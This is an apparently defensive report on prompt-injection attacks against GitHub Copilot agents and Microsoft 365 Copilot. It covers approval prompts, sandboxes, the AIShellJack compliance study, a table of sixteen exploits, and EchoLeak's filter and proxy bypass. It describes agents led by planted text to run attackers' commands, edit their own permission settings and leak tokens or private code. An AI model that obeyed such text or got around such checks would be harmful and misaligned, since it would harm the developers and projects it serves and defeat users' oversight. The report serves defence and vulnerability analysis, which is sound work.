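In late 2026, people who run Copilot on their own machines still rely mainly on approval prompts for protection. A sandbox or container would limit what a hijacked agent could do even if an approval prompt failed, but users generally have to set one up themselves. The best published measurements of how often Copilot follows planted instructions date from 2025, and the researchers took them with approval prompts turned off.

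### Approval rules for terminal commands

Programmers often join several commands on one line, so at the default, manual permission level VS Code checks each command separately. If a line lists the files in a folder and then deletes one, the whole line needs approval, because listing can normally run without approval but deleting can't. This stops an attacker from hiding a risky command behind a harmless one, as long as VS Code recognises every part of the line. It can fail to do so, for example, with commands for zsh, the standard shell on Macs, because it analyses them with the grammar of a different shell, bash, and can miss syntax that differs between the two.

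Users can add their own rules, such as one that always requires approval for a certain command. Such a rule does not block the command, and the newer agent runtime may not even prompt the user, because it can approve commands it classifies as read-only, or ones that will run in a sandbox, before it checks the user's rules. If it misclassified a command as read-only, as Copilot CLI did in PromptArmor's attack, a user's rule requiring approval for that command would have no effect.

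Saved approvals leave another gap. A user can approve a command once, for the session or permanently, and can approve either the exact command or any command that begins the same way. VS Code's own example of an approved beginning is `npm run build`, which runs the build steps defined in a JavaScript project's files. If planted text later gets the agent to change those steps, the command looks the same, so the old approval still applies. One-time approval is safer but prompts the user more often.

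In VS Code's Agents window, a user can have the agent work in a separate worktree, which is a second working copy of the project. These sessions always use the Allow all level, so they have no approval prompts. The worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's own, but VS Code warns that it does not separate the agent from the rest of the machine or from outside services. A programmer could easily choose a worktree for safety and end up with less protection than in an ordinary session.

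Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about Autopilot, which keeps the agent working until it decides the task is finished. The guide to approvals says that Autopilot approves every tool call, while the security guide says that it controls whether the agent keeps working, not the permission level. Until Microsoft reconciles the two, users should assume that Autopilot will not ask them anything.

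### Web addresses

By default, the web-fetch tool requires the user's approval before it contacts a new site, which can stop a leak to an unfamiliar server if the user notices the address. The older runtime also requires approval before it adds the fetched page to the conversation. This second check applies even to sites on the trusted-domains list, because a trustworthy site can contain text written by strangers. The newer runtime lacks this check, so when Microsoft removes the older one in February 2027, users will lose a chance to block hostile text before it reaches the model, unless Microsoft adds a replacement. The loss may be modest in practice because many people probably approved the second dialog without studying the page, but careful users could have caught visible instructions.

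### Files outside the workspace

When Copilot's file tools request access to a file outside the workspace, the user approves reading and editing separately. The approval prompt can also offer to approve a whole folder, which according to VS Code covers the entire git repository containing the file, if there is one. A user who wants the agent to correct one page of notes in another project could therefore let it edit all of that project's code.

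These limits protect personal files and other projects, but not secrets inside the workspace. The separate confirmation for sensitive files applies to editing them, not reading them.

Terminal commands can also write files, so VS Code tries to detect commands that would write outside the workspace and, by default, asks the user before running them. The setting is experimental, and detection is limited. If the user has approved commands for the session, VS Code also exempts the system's temporary folder. Commands that write inside the workspace do not trigger this check, although they can change scripts that a developer will run later.

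### Sandboxes and containers

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, whereas an approval prompt controls whether it runs at all. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the command and every program it starts, whether a person approved the command, a saved rule allowed it, or the session was set to Allow all. A sandbox is much better suited to defending against prompt injection because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the attack.

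According to VS Code's documentation, a sandbox can protect files such as SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other computers. It can also keep commands away from the shell's configuration files, where an attacker might leave code to run at the next login. Sandboxing is in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows, and the documentation advises users to turn it on where their system supports it.

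Turning on the sandbox leaves outbound connections open until someone restricts them, so a sandboxed command can still send the project's code to a stranger's server. The newer runtime may also run sandboxed commands without prompting the user, so someone who keeps the default network setting might see fewer prompts and have nothing blocking a leak. A programmer worried about stolen code should restrict the network when turning on the sandbox.

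Copilot's built-in file tools work outside the sandbox, under the ordinary permission rules. The sandbox applies to MCP servers only if someone has configured it that way. Some credentials may also remain accessible inside the sandbox, including those for git and GitHub's command-line program, because many useful commands need them.

Copilot CLI has a similar sandbox. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says that it covers most of the commands and tools the CLI runs, and that once the user enables it, it stays on for later sessions. It requires a recent release of Windows 11 with particular updates on Windows, and two additional programs on Linux. In the Copilot desktop app, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the shell fails to start if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen limits, instead of running without them.

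Containers isolate the whole development environment, including the agent's file tools, which the sandbox does not cover. According to GitHub, setting one up in VS Code takes a single configuration file. The protection depends on the configuration, because a container can have full internet access or a connection to folders on the host machine. A Codespace also isolates the agent, but gives it a repository token that it can leak, as in RoguePilot.

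### What an organisation can enforce

A company can restrict which permission levels, tools and agent runtimes its programmers use, and which networks the agents may reach. It can also require sandboxing and prevent users from turning it off. These are the strongest controls that Copilot offers on a user's machine, because programmers cannot remove them. But an administrator has to set them up, and someone working alone on a public project may not have one.

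If a company sets Manual as the default but does not block the other levels, any employee can still switch to Allow all. Policies also differ between runtimes. According to VS Code, a policy that makes a tool ineligible for automatic approval does not necessarily force a person to confirm each use in a Copilot session. An administrator could reasonably assume the opposite from the policy's name, so it is worth testing a policy before relying on it.

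VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coding agents. Neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both when those settings apply. An administrator can exempt an agent, which then runs without the same restrictions.

### Limits on tokens

GitHub (2025) lists limited access to sensitive data among its security principles for agents. In line with this principle, the coding agent is restricted to one repository by default, but this restriction did not keep the token secret in Guan's attack.

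A programmer's own computer has no equivalent automatic limit. The agent may be able to use any credential its commands can find, including one that gives access to every repository the programmer works on. VS Code recommends using credentials with only the permissions a task needs, but users have to limit the permissions themselves.

Settings in the editor do not carry over to agents in the cloud. Cloud automations that run unattended are still in preview, and VS Code suggests requiring write access to trigger them where appropriate. That would prevent a stranger from starting an automation directly, but a stranger's text could still reach one that a maintainer starts. Private details in the output could also reach more people than expected, because anyone with access to the repository may be able to read the logs even if the automation is private.

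A user whose token is stolen has to revoke it with the service that issued it. Clearing saved approvals in VS Code does not cancel the token.

### Scanners that check code and not Copilot

GitHub has added several security scanners that protect Copilot users against prompt injection less than their names suggest. AI applications scanning, for example, looks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents that GitHub's customers are building. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the pull request scan and the general AI scan have separate settings, and turning on one does not turn on the other.

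Suppose a travel company writes an assistant that reads customers' emails and can change their bookings. The scanner might warn the programmers that text in an email could redirect the assistant. Fixing this would make the product safer, but the programmers would be just as exposed to prompt injection when they used Copilot to build it, because the scanner does not examine issues before Copilot reads them or decide whether Copilot may run a command.

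In July 2026, GitHub added a related check to CodeQL, its older code scanner. The new query looks for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*, 2026). It also helps people find weaknesses in the software they write.

The general AI scan does not run on pull requests from forks, which are how outsiders normally submit code. Its findings are advisory and cannot block a merge. GitHub designed the scanner not to use a project's instruction files, so an attacker cannot direct it through a poisoned `copilot-instructions.md`.

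The coding agent automatically scans its own work. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, reports that GitHub added these scans in October 2025 and that the agent describes any attempted fix in its pull request. The scans help when the model writes careless code or copies a key into a file by mistake, but they are less dependable against someone who tries to evade them, as Guan did.

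### The AIShellJack experiment

Liu and colleagues built an automated test system called AIShellJack to measure how often coding agents carry out commands planted in instruction files. They used 314 payloads, or planted requests, based on a library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects attacks. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some only listed information about the computer, while others searched for passwords, created user accounts or arranged for a program to run again later.

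Most payloads described an action in ordinary language and left the model to work out the command. Liu and colleagues removed words such as "steal" and "adversary" from the descriptions and presented each action as a debugging step that the agent had to complete first.

Each test went as follows:

1. The system opened a fresh copy of the editor with a real open-source project and an instruction file containing one payload.
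2. It asked the agent to refactor the project, meaning to reorganise the code without changing what it does, and to follow the instruction file.
3. It gave the agent up to 180 seconds and recorded every terminal command.
4. It compared those commands with the one the payload was meant to produce.

Liu and colleagues compared Copilot in VS Code 1.102 with Cursor, testing the same two models in each on a single TypeScript project of about 8,000 lines.

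| Model | Copilot success rate | Copilot successes out of 314 | Cursor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | about 164 | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | about 129 | 76.8% |

Liu and colleagues report inconsistent figures for Cursor with Gemini, 76.8% in the main text and 73.9% in the breakdown of outcomes. Either way, Copilot did considerably better than Cursor with both models. Since the models were the same, the difference probably came from the software around them, such as its standing instructions, its tools or the way it presented the instruction file. The study did not test these explanations separately, but the result still weakens GitHub's argument that injection depends on the model and so lies outside VS Code's control.

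### What counted as a success

The scoring software split the expected command into pieces and looked for matching ones in what the agent had run. A test succeeded if at least a fifth of the pieces matched, or if even one matched that was not part of routine preparation such as creating a folder. The software treated some different commands as equivalent because two programs can often do the same job.

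This standard is generous, so two of the researchers checked 339 of the study's 2,826 results by hand. The software had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, but only 89.6% of those successes had carried out the whole malicious action. If that proportion held for Copilot, the whole action would have been carried out in about 147 of the Claude tests and 116 of the Gemini tests. These are rough estimates, because Liu and colleagues gave no separate figure for Copilot.

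Counting partial matches is a reasonable way to measure whether the model obeyed the planted text, since a command may fail only because the test machine lacks a file that a victim would have. It is a poorer measure of damage, partly because a command that lists system information counted as much as one that searched for passwords.

The attacks also failed in different ways depending on the model. Copilot ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests with Gemini and 21.3% with Claude. It ran no commands at all in 11.5% of tests with Gemini and 26.8% with Claude. Gemini may have recognised the payloads as suspicious, or it may simply have continued the refactoring. The study did not collect the agents' conversations or reasoning, so it cannot show which happened.

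Gemini's rate was lower overall, but not for every kind of attack. In 14 tests that involved looking for poorly protected credentials, Copilot complied 11 times with Gemini and 8 times with Claude. With so few tests, the gap could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to choose Gemini as the safer model based on its overall rate alone.

Each test ran only once, so any single result is unreliable. The totals are less affected. If the tests were independent, chance would move a rate by about five or six percentage points either way. A bigger weakness is that all of Copilot's results came from one project. When Liu and colleagues tried Cursor's automatic mode on five projects, the rate varied from 66.9% to 84.1%.

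### Why the rates do not measure approval prompts

Before the tests, Liu and colleagues turned on auto-approve in VS Code and emptied its list of commands excluded from auto-approval, so every command the model requested could run immediately. The 52.2% and 41.1% measure how often the model complied with the payload, not how often an approval prompt would have stopped it.

For a user with prompts on, two things have to happen. The model has to request the attacker's command, and the command has to get through, either because no prompt appears or because the user approves it. If *m* is the share of attempts in which the model makes the request, and *a* is the share of those requests that get through, then

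attack success rate = *m* × *a*

The study set *a* to 1, which assumes that users approve every request. The Claude figure would fall from 52.2% to about 5% if users approved only one request in ten, but would hardly change if they approved nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues did not measure *a* and leave a study of how developers actually behave to future work.

Approval prompts for terminal commands would not stop every version of the attack. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told the agent to put the malicious command in one of the project's source files, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). A developer who later ran the program would also run the command, without the agent requesting a terminal command. The percentage shouldn't be applied to Copilot, because the researchers had otherwise tested that project only in Cursor. But Copilot also edits source files without asking,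 so an attacker could use the same method.

### How far the figures apply

The instruction file gave the attacker an advantage, especially because the user's request referred to it. A model might be less likely to follow the same text in a stranger's issue or on a web page. But in a smaller experiment with 20 payloads in Cursor, the user's request made little difference: at least 15 attacks succeeded with every version of the request, including those that did not mention the file.

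The wording of the planted text mattered far more. Depending on which of five versions was used, between 0 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. A clumsy attacker might therefore succeed against Copilot much less often than the headline rates indicate, while a skilled one might succeed more often, since Liu and colleagues used direct, undisguised language.

The study tested two Copilot models from 2025 in VS Code 1.102. That version predates the editor's confirmation for sensitive files, although auto-approve can bypass that check. The rates are good evidence that the two models often followed planted instructions, but they don't estimate how today's Copilot would respond.

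Newer figures do not settle that question. The 50% success rate from Adversa AI's October 2026 test of Copilot CLI could come from very few runs. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) repeated each attack five times on real GitHub workflows, but they tested Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, not Copilot.

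## What the developer cases add to the record of Copilot exploits

The table compares sixteen attacks on Copilot. "Permission" means Copilot now asks the user before a step the attack depended on. "Exfiltration channel" means GitHub or Microsoft closed the route the attack used to send data out. "Trigger" means they stopped the event that set off the attack. Days are counted from the researcher's report to the fix.

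| Attack | Entry point | What the victim does | Harm | What the fix changed | Days | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat images, 2024 | Source file | Asks about the file | Conversation leaked | Exfiltration channel | 108 at most | None known |
| Web-fetch tool | Issue | Asks about the issue | Token leaked | Permission | Unknown | Probably CVE-2025-21264 |
| Simple Browser | Issue | Asks about the issue | Token leaked | Permission | Unknown | None known |
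| MCP configuration | Issue | Asks about the issue | Program started | Permission | Unknown | None known |
| Approval settings | Project file | Asks about the file | Commands run | Permission | 44 (Visual Studio), 74 (VS Code) | CVE-2025-53773 |
| CamoLeak | Pull request | Asks about the pull request | Private code leaked | Exfiltration channel | 45 to 74 | None known |
| Issue edited after assignment | Issue | Assigns it to Copilot | Repository secrets exposed | Trigger | 2, then 41 to 71 for the race | None known |
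| Planted backdoor | Issue | Assigns it, merges the result | Backdoor in an application | Nothing announced | No known fix | None known |
| File name | Project file | Sends any message, may approve commands | System file leaked | Nothing | No fix | None known |
| New settings file | Issue | Starts a mode on the issue | Commands run | Permission | Unknown | CVE-2025-62222 |
| Workspace file | Project file | Trusts it, asks for help | Commands run | Not stated | Unknown | CVE-2025-64660 |
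| RoguePilot | Issue and pull request | Opens a Codespace from the issue | Token stolen | Not stated | Unknown | None known |
| Patch tool | Issue | Opens a Codespace from the issue | Commands run, token stolen | Probably permission | Unknown | Probably CVE-2026-41109 |
| CLI read-only command | README | Asks about the project | Malware run | Nothing announced | No known fix | None confirmed |
| Published tokens | Issue | Assigns it to Copilot | Tokens published | Nothing announced | No known fix | None known |
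| SymJack | Instruction file | Approves a copy | Program run | Nothing announced | No known fix | None known |

The table omits GitLost, which Noma most likely demonstrated with Claude. It also omits attacks that only changed Copilot's suggestions or that worked because the user had turned off approval prompts.

Every attack needed the victim to do something, but this was usually an ordinary task, such as asking about an issue. Repair times are available for only four of the sixteen attacks, too few to show whether the companies have become faster at fixing them.

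### Which fixes held

Fixes that removed a feature completely have lasted better than partial restrictions. No one has publicly reported a new image leak in VS Code since Rehberger received confirmation of a fix in June 2024, or on github.com since GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat in August 2025. Among the partial restrictions, VS Code's list of trusted domains had a flaw in how it matched domains, and Mayraz got around GitHub's Content Security Policy by using GitHub's own image proxy.

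GitHub also removed a capability when it stopped outsiders from starting workflows that the coding agent had written. adnanthekhan contrasts the agent with Dependabot, GitHub's older service for updating a project's dependencies. Workflows that Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, which limits what a malicious package can steal. For Copilot, GitHub let workflows run with their normal privileges and relied on a maintainer's approval. The Dependabot model is safer and doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can be inconvenient for projects whose tests need the usual secrets.

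Fixes that added a user confirmation have been less durable. Microsoft introduced the confirmation for sensitive files on 11 September 2025 and disclosed two ways around it on 11 November. In May 2026, ahacker1 published the patch-tool bypass. These attacks kept the confirmation from appearing, so attackers did not need to persuade the user to approve the sensitive edit.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the approval prompts. Researchers have more reason to attack a check that guards command execution than to look for another way to load an image. GitHub could also give up images without losing much, but a coding agent that cannot edit files is of little use.

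None of the published fixes changed how the model treats the untrusted text it receives. GitHub's filters reduce the hidden text that reaches the model, and adnanthekhan reports that GitHub also closed a route through image descriptions. Newer models may resist injection better, but neither company has presented changing the model as the fix for any of these attacks.

Microsoft's advisories classify the flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Microsoft filed CVE-2025-53773 and CVE-2025-62222 under command injection and CVE-2025-64660 under improper access control. For a related bypass, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) uses a category for failing to check the output of generative AI. The catalogue also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but none of the four advisories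 uses it. The classifications match the repairs, which were in the software that acts on the model's output. As a result, a customer can't find these flaws by searching for CWE-1427.

### What CVE-2025-62222 and CVE-2025-64660 cover

In CVE-2025-62222, a GitHub issue can run an attacker's code once the user enables a certain mode on it, according to Microsoft, which does not name the mode. The flaw affected the Copilot Chat extension from version 0.27.0 until Microsoft fixed it in 0.32.5.

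In Microsoft's description of CVE-2025-64660, an attacker with some access to a repository places a malicious file there. The victim has to trust the file in VS Code and ask Copilot for help. Microsoft fixed this flaw in VS Code 1.106.2 on 20 November 2025, so a user needed to update both the extension and the editor to be safe from both attacks.

The official description does not explain what the malicious file makes Copilot do, but The Hacker News (2025) does in its coverage of research on AI coding tools. The planted text makes the agent edit a `.code-workspace` file, which holds the settings for a VS Code window with several project folders open. The edited settings can then lead to code execution.

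A workspace file might be named `shop.code-workspace`, which does not begin with a dot, so the default confirmation rule for dotfiles would not have applied to it. This probably explains how the attack got past the September protection, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a social media post in which Ari Marzuk describes that flaw as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft credits him, among other researchers, with finding both flaws. Rehberger's method turns on auto-approve, but The Hacker News also associates CVE-2025-53773 with a method in which the planted text changes an editor setting to point to the attacker's program. Preventing Copilot from changing the auto-approve setting would therefore not have been enough.

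Microsoft initially understated the severity of CVE-2025-64660. The change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) shows that Microsoft first described the flaw as a security feature bypass with a CVSS score of 5.7. Five days later, it changed the description to code execution and the score to 8.0. Microsoft called the correction informational because the update had not changed. The correction was only informational for anyone who had already installed the update, but a company that installs urgent fixes first might have postponed this one because of the lower score. Intruder's page still gives the original score and description.

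### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email, documents and Teams chats. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3.

The attack began with an ordinary email to an employee:

1. The email contained instructions that seemed to be for the recipient and never mentioned AI. This wording got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
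2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential text in the address of an image. It used a form of Markdown that Microsoft's link filter did not recognise.
4. The browser requested the image automatically. Microsoft's Content Security Policy blocked unknown servers but allowed a Teams service that fetched outside addresses, and this service passed the data to the attacker.

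The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, so Aim Security called the attack zero-click. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

CamoLeak worked much like EchoLeak. In both, an attacker supplied the text, the assistant read private data with the victim's access, and an automatic image request carried the data out through a proxy that the site's security policy allowed. GitHub's proxy was harder to misuse because it required a signature for each address. Mayraz therefore had to spell out the data one character at a time, while the Teams service used in EchoLeak accepted an address that already contained the stolen text. CamoLeak also required the victim to ask about the attacker's pull request, but EchoLeak could work when the victim asked about something else.

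### What is new in developer tools

EchoLeak let an attacker read a company's data but not change anything. In half of the attacks in the table, the attacker could run code on a developer's machine or in a Codespace. Even with images turned off, such code can search for passwords, install a program that survives a restart, or attack other systems the developer can reach.

Developer tools also give an agent access to files that control its own permissions. Workspace Trust already addresses settings that arrive with a stranger's project, but if an agent can edit files freely, text planted anywhere in its input can lead it to change its permission settings. EchoLeak did not require Microsoft 365 Copilot to change its settings, since the attacker only needed it to write an answer.

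The damage can also spread to people who have never used Copilot. A leak from Microsoft 365 harms the company that owns the data and perhaps its customers, but if an attacker adds a backdoor to a popular package, everyone who installs the new version may be at risk. The Trail of Bits demonstration depended on a maintainer merging the change, and Orca Security showed the theft of a token with write access, not an attack on a project's users. But a method that fools only a few maintainers could still do a lot of harm if one of them runs a widely used project.

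Text from strangers is less new, since anyone can email an employee. But a company can filter or quarantine outside email, and its staff don't normally carry out tasks for unknown senders. Public projects invite strangers to file issues, and maintainers are expected to act on them. When a maintainer assigns an issue to the coding agent or opens a Codespace from it, the stranger's text becomes the task, so the model can't ignore every request in it.

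### Which findings received a CVE

Findings were much more likely to receive a CVE if customers had to install the fix. Microsoft issued CVEs for flaws in VS Code, Visual Studio and the Copilot Chat extension, and GitHub issued them for flaws in Copilot CLI. CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's own service, has no known CVE. The two attacks that stole secrets through the coding agent have no known CVE either, although GitHub paid bounties for both. The planted backdoor is documented mainly in Trail of Bits' own post.

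This pattern is understandable, because companies use CVEs largely to find software they need to update. But in June 2024 Microsoft said it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud products even when customers had nothing to install, and it later did so for EchoLeak. Microsoft owns GitHub, yet CamoLeak has no known CVE, even though it used a similar method and Legit Security gave it a score of 9.6. A comparison of the two products based on their CVEs would therefore leave out CamoLeak.

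The gap has also allowed a false identifier to spread. Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product's weaknesses, lists CamoLeak as CVE-2025-59145. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail* assigns that number to the compromised color-name package. Adversa AI says that critical and high-severity CVEs anchor its scores for Copilot, so the error may also have affected those scores.

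### What customers can learn from the advisories

GitHub and Microsoft divide responsibility, which makes the record harder to follow. Tenable had to take its file-name report from GitHub to Microsoft, and SecurityWeek and The Hacker News (2026) disagree about which company fixed RoguePilot. Customers who want to know whether an attack still works may have to check the researcher's post, GitHub's changelog, VS Code's release notes and Microsoft's advisories.

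Searching for "Copilot" can also miss relevant records. Microsoft's title for CVE-2025-62222 mentions "Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code" but not Copilot, although the affected product is the Copilot Chat extension. For CVE-2025-64660, Microsoft lists every VS Code version from 1.0.0 as affected. Version 1.0.0 came out in 2016, years before Copilot existed, so customers can use the range to find a safe version but not to determine when the vulnerability was introduced.

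Some advisories give few details about the attack. heise online's *Malicious code loophole in Microsoft Agentic AI and Visual Studio closed* reported that an attacker could use CVE-2025-55319 to run code over a network, but further details were unknown. Withholding details gives customers time to update before attackers can copy the method. It is harder to justify when the missing details include what a user has to do or which feature to turn off.

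Two advisories from 2026 show how confusing short descriptions can be. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026), the security company STAR Labs' copy of the entry for CVE-2026-45482, attributes the flaw to an insecure default that can disclose information over a network. The accompanying rating, 8.4, is for a local attack that requires no action by the victim and can also alter data and disrupt the system. INCIBE describes the same CVE as a path-traversal flaw. STAR Labs lists CVE-2026-50519 with the same one-sentence description, but with a score of 6.5 and a rating for a network attack that requires the victim to act. A customer could install both updates without knowing which feature had been unsafe or how the flaws differed.

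### Evidence of real attacks

No public source reports criminals using any of the Copilot attacks in the table. Microsoft marked CVE-2025-53773, CVE-2025-62222 and CVE-2025-64660 as not exploited. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) lists the same status for CVE-2026-41109. The OECD monitor classifies the CamoLeak disclosure as an incident, but its explanation refers to the risk of a breach and potential harm, and names no victim.

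These statements are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the companies and agencies recorded most of them around the time of publication. CISA assessed all three of the 2025 flaws within two days of their disclosure and entered "none" under exploitation, which in its system means no known attacks and no public demonstration. It gave CVE-2025-53773 that rating on 13 August 2025, a day after Embrace The Red had published videos of the attack, and the CVE record already linked to the post. The rating was therefore wrong about the demonstration, and neither it nor Microsoft's early status rules out later attacks.

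The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate listed with Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-53773 in June 2026 was about 12%, higher than for roughly 94% of the flaws the system scores. The one listed for CVE-2025-62222 in October 2026 was 0.8%. The system takes public exploit code into account, so Rehberger's demonstrations may explain much of the difference. Neither estimate is evidence that an attack took place.

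Attacks could also go unnoticed. Adversa AI reports that, by default, Copilot sessions on a user's machine do not produce a structured log of commands and file changes that a security team could inspect. A victim might find a stolen token in use and be unable to trace the theft to a GitHub issue that Copilot had read weeks earlier. In June 2026, Microsoft reported injection attempts in public repositories. These attempts show that people were trying similar methods outside published demonstrations, but not that they had succeeded against Copilot.
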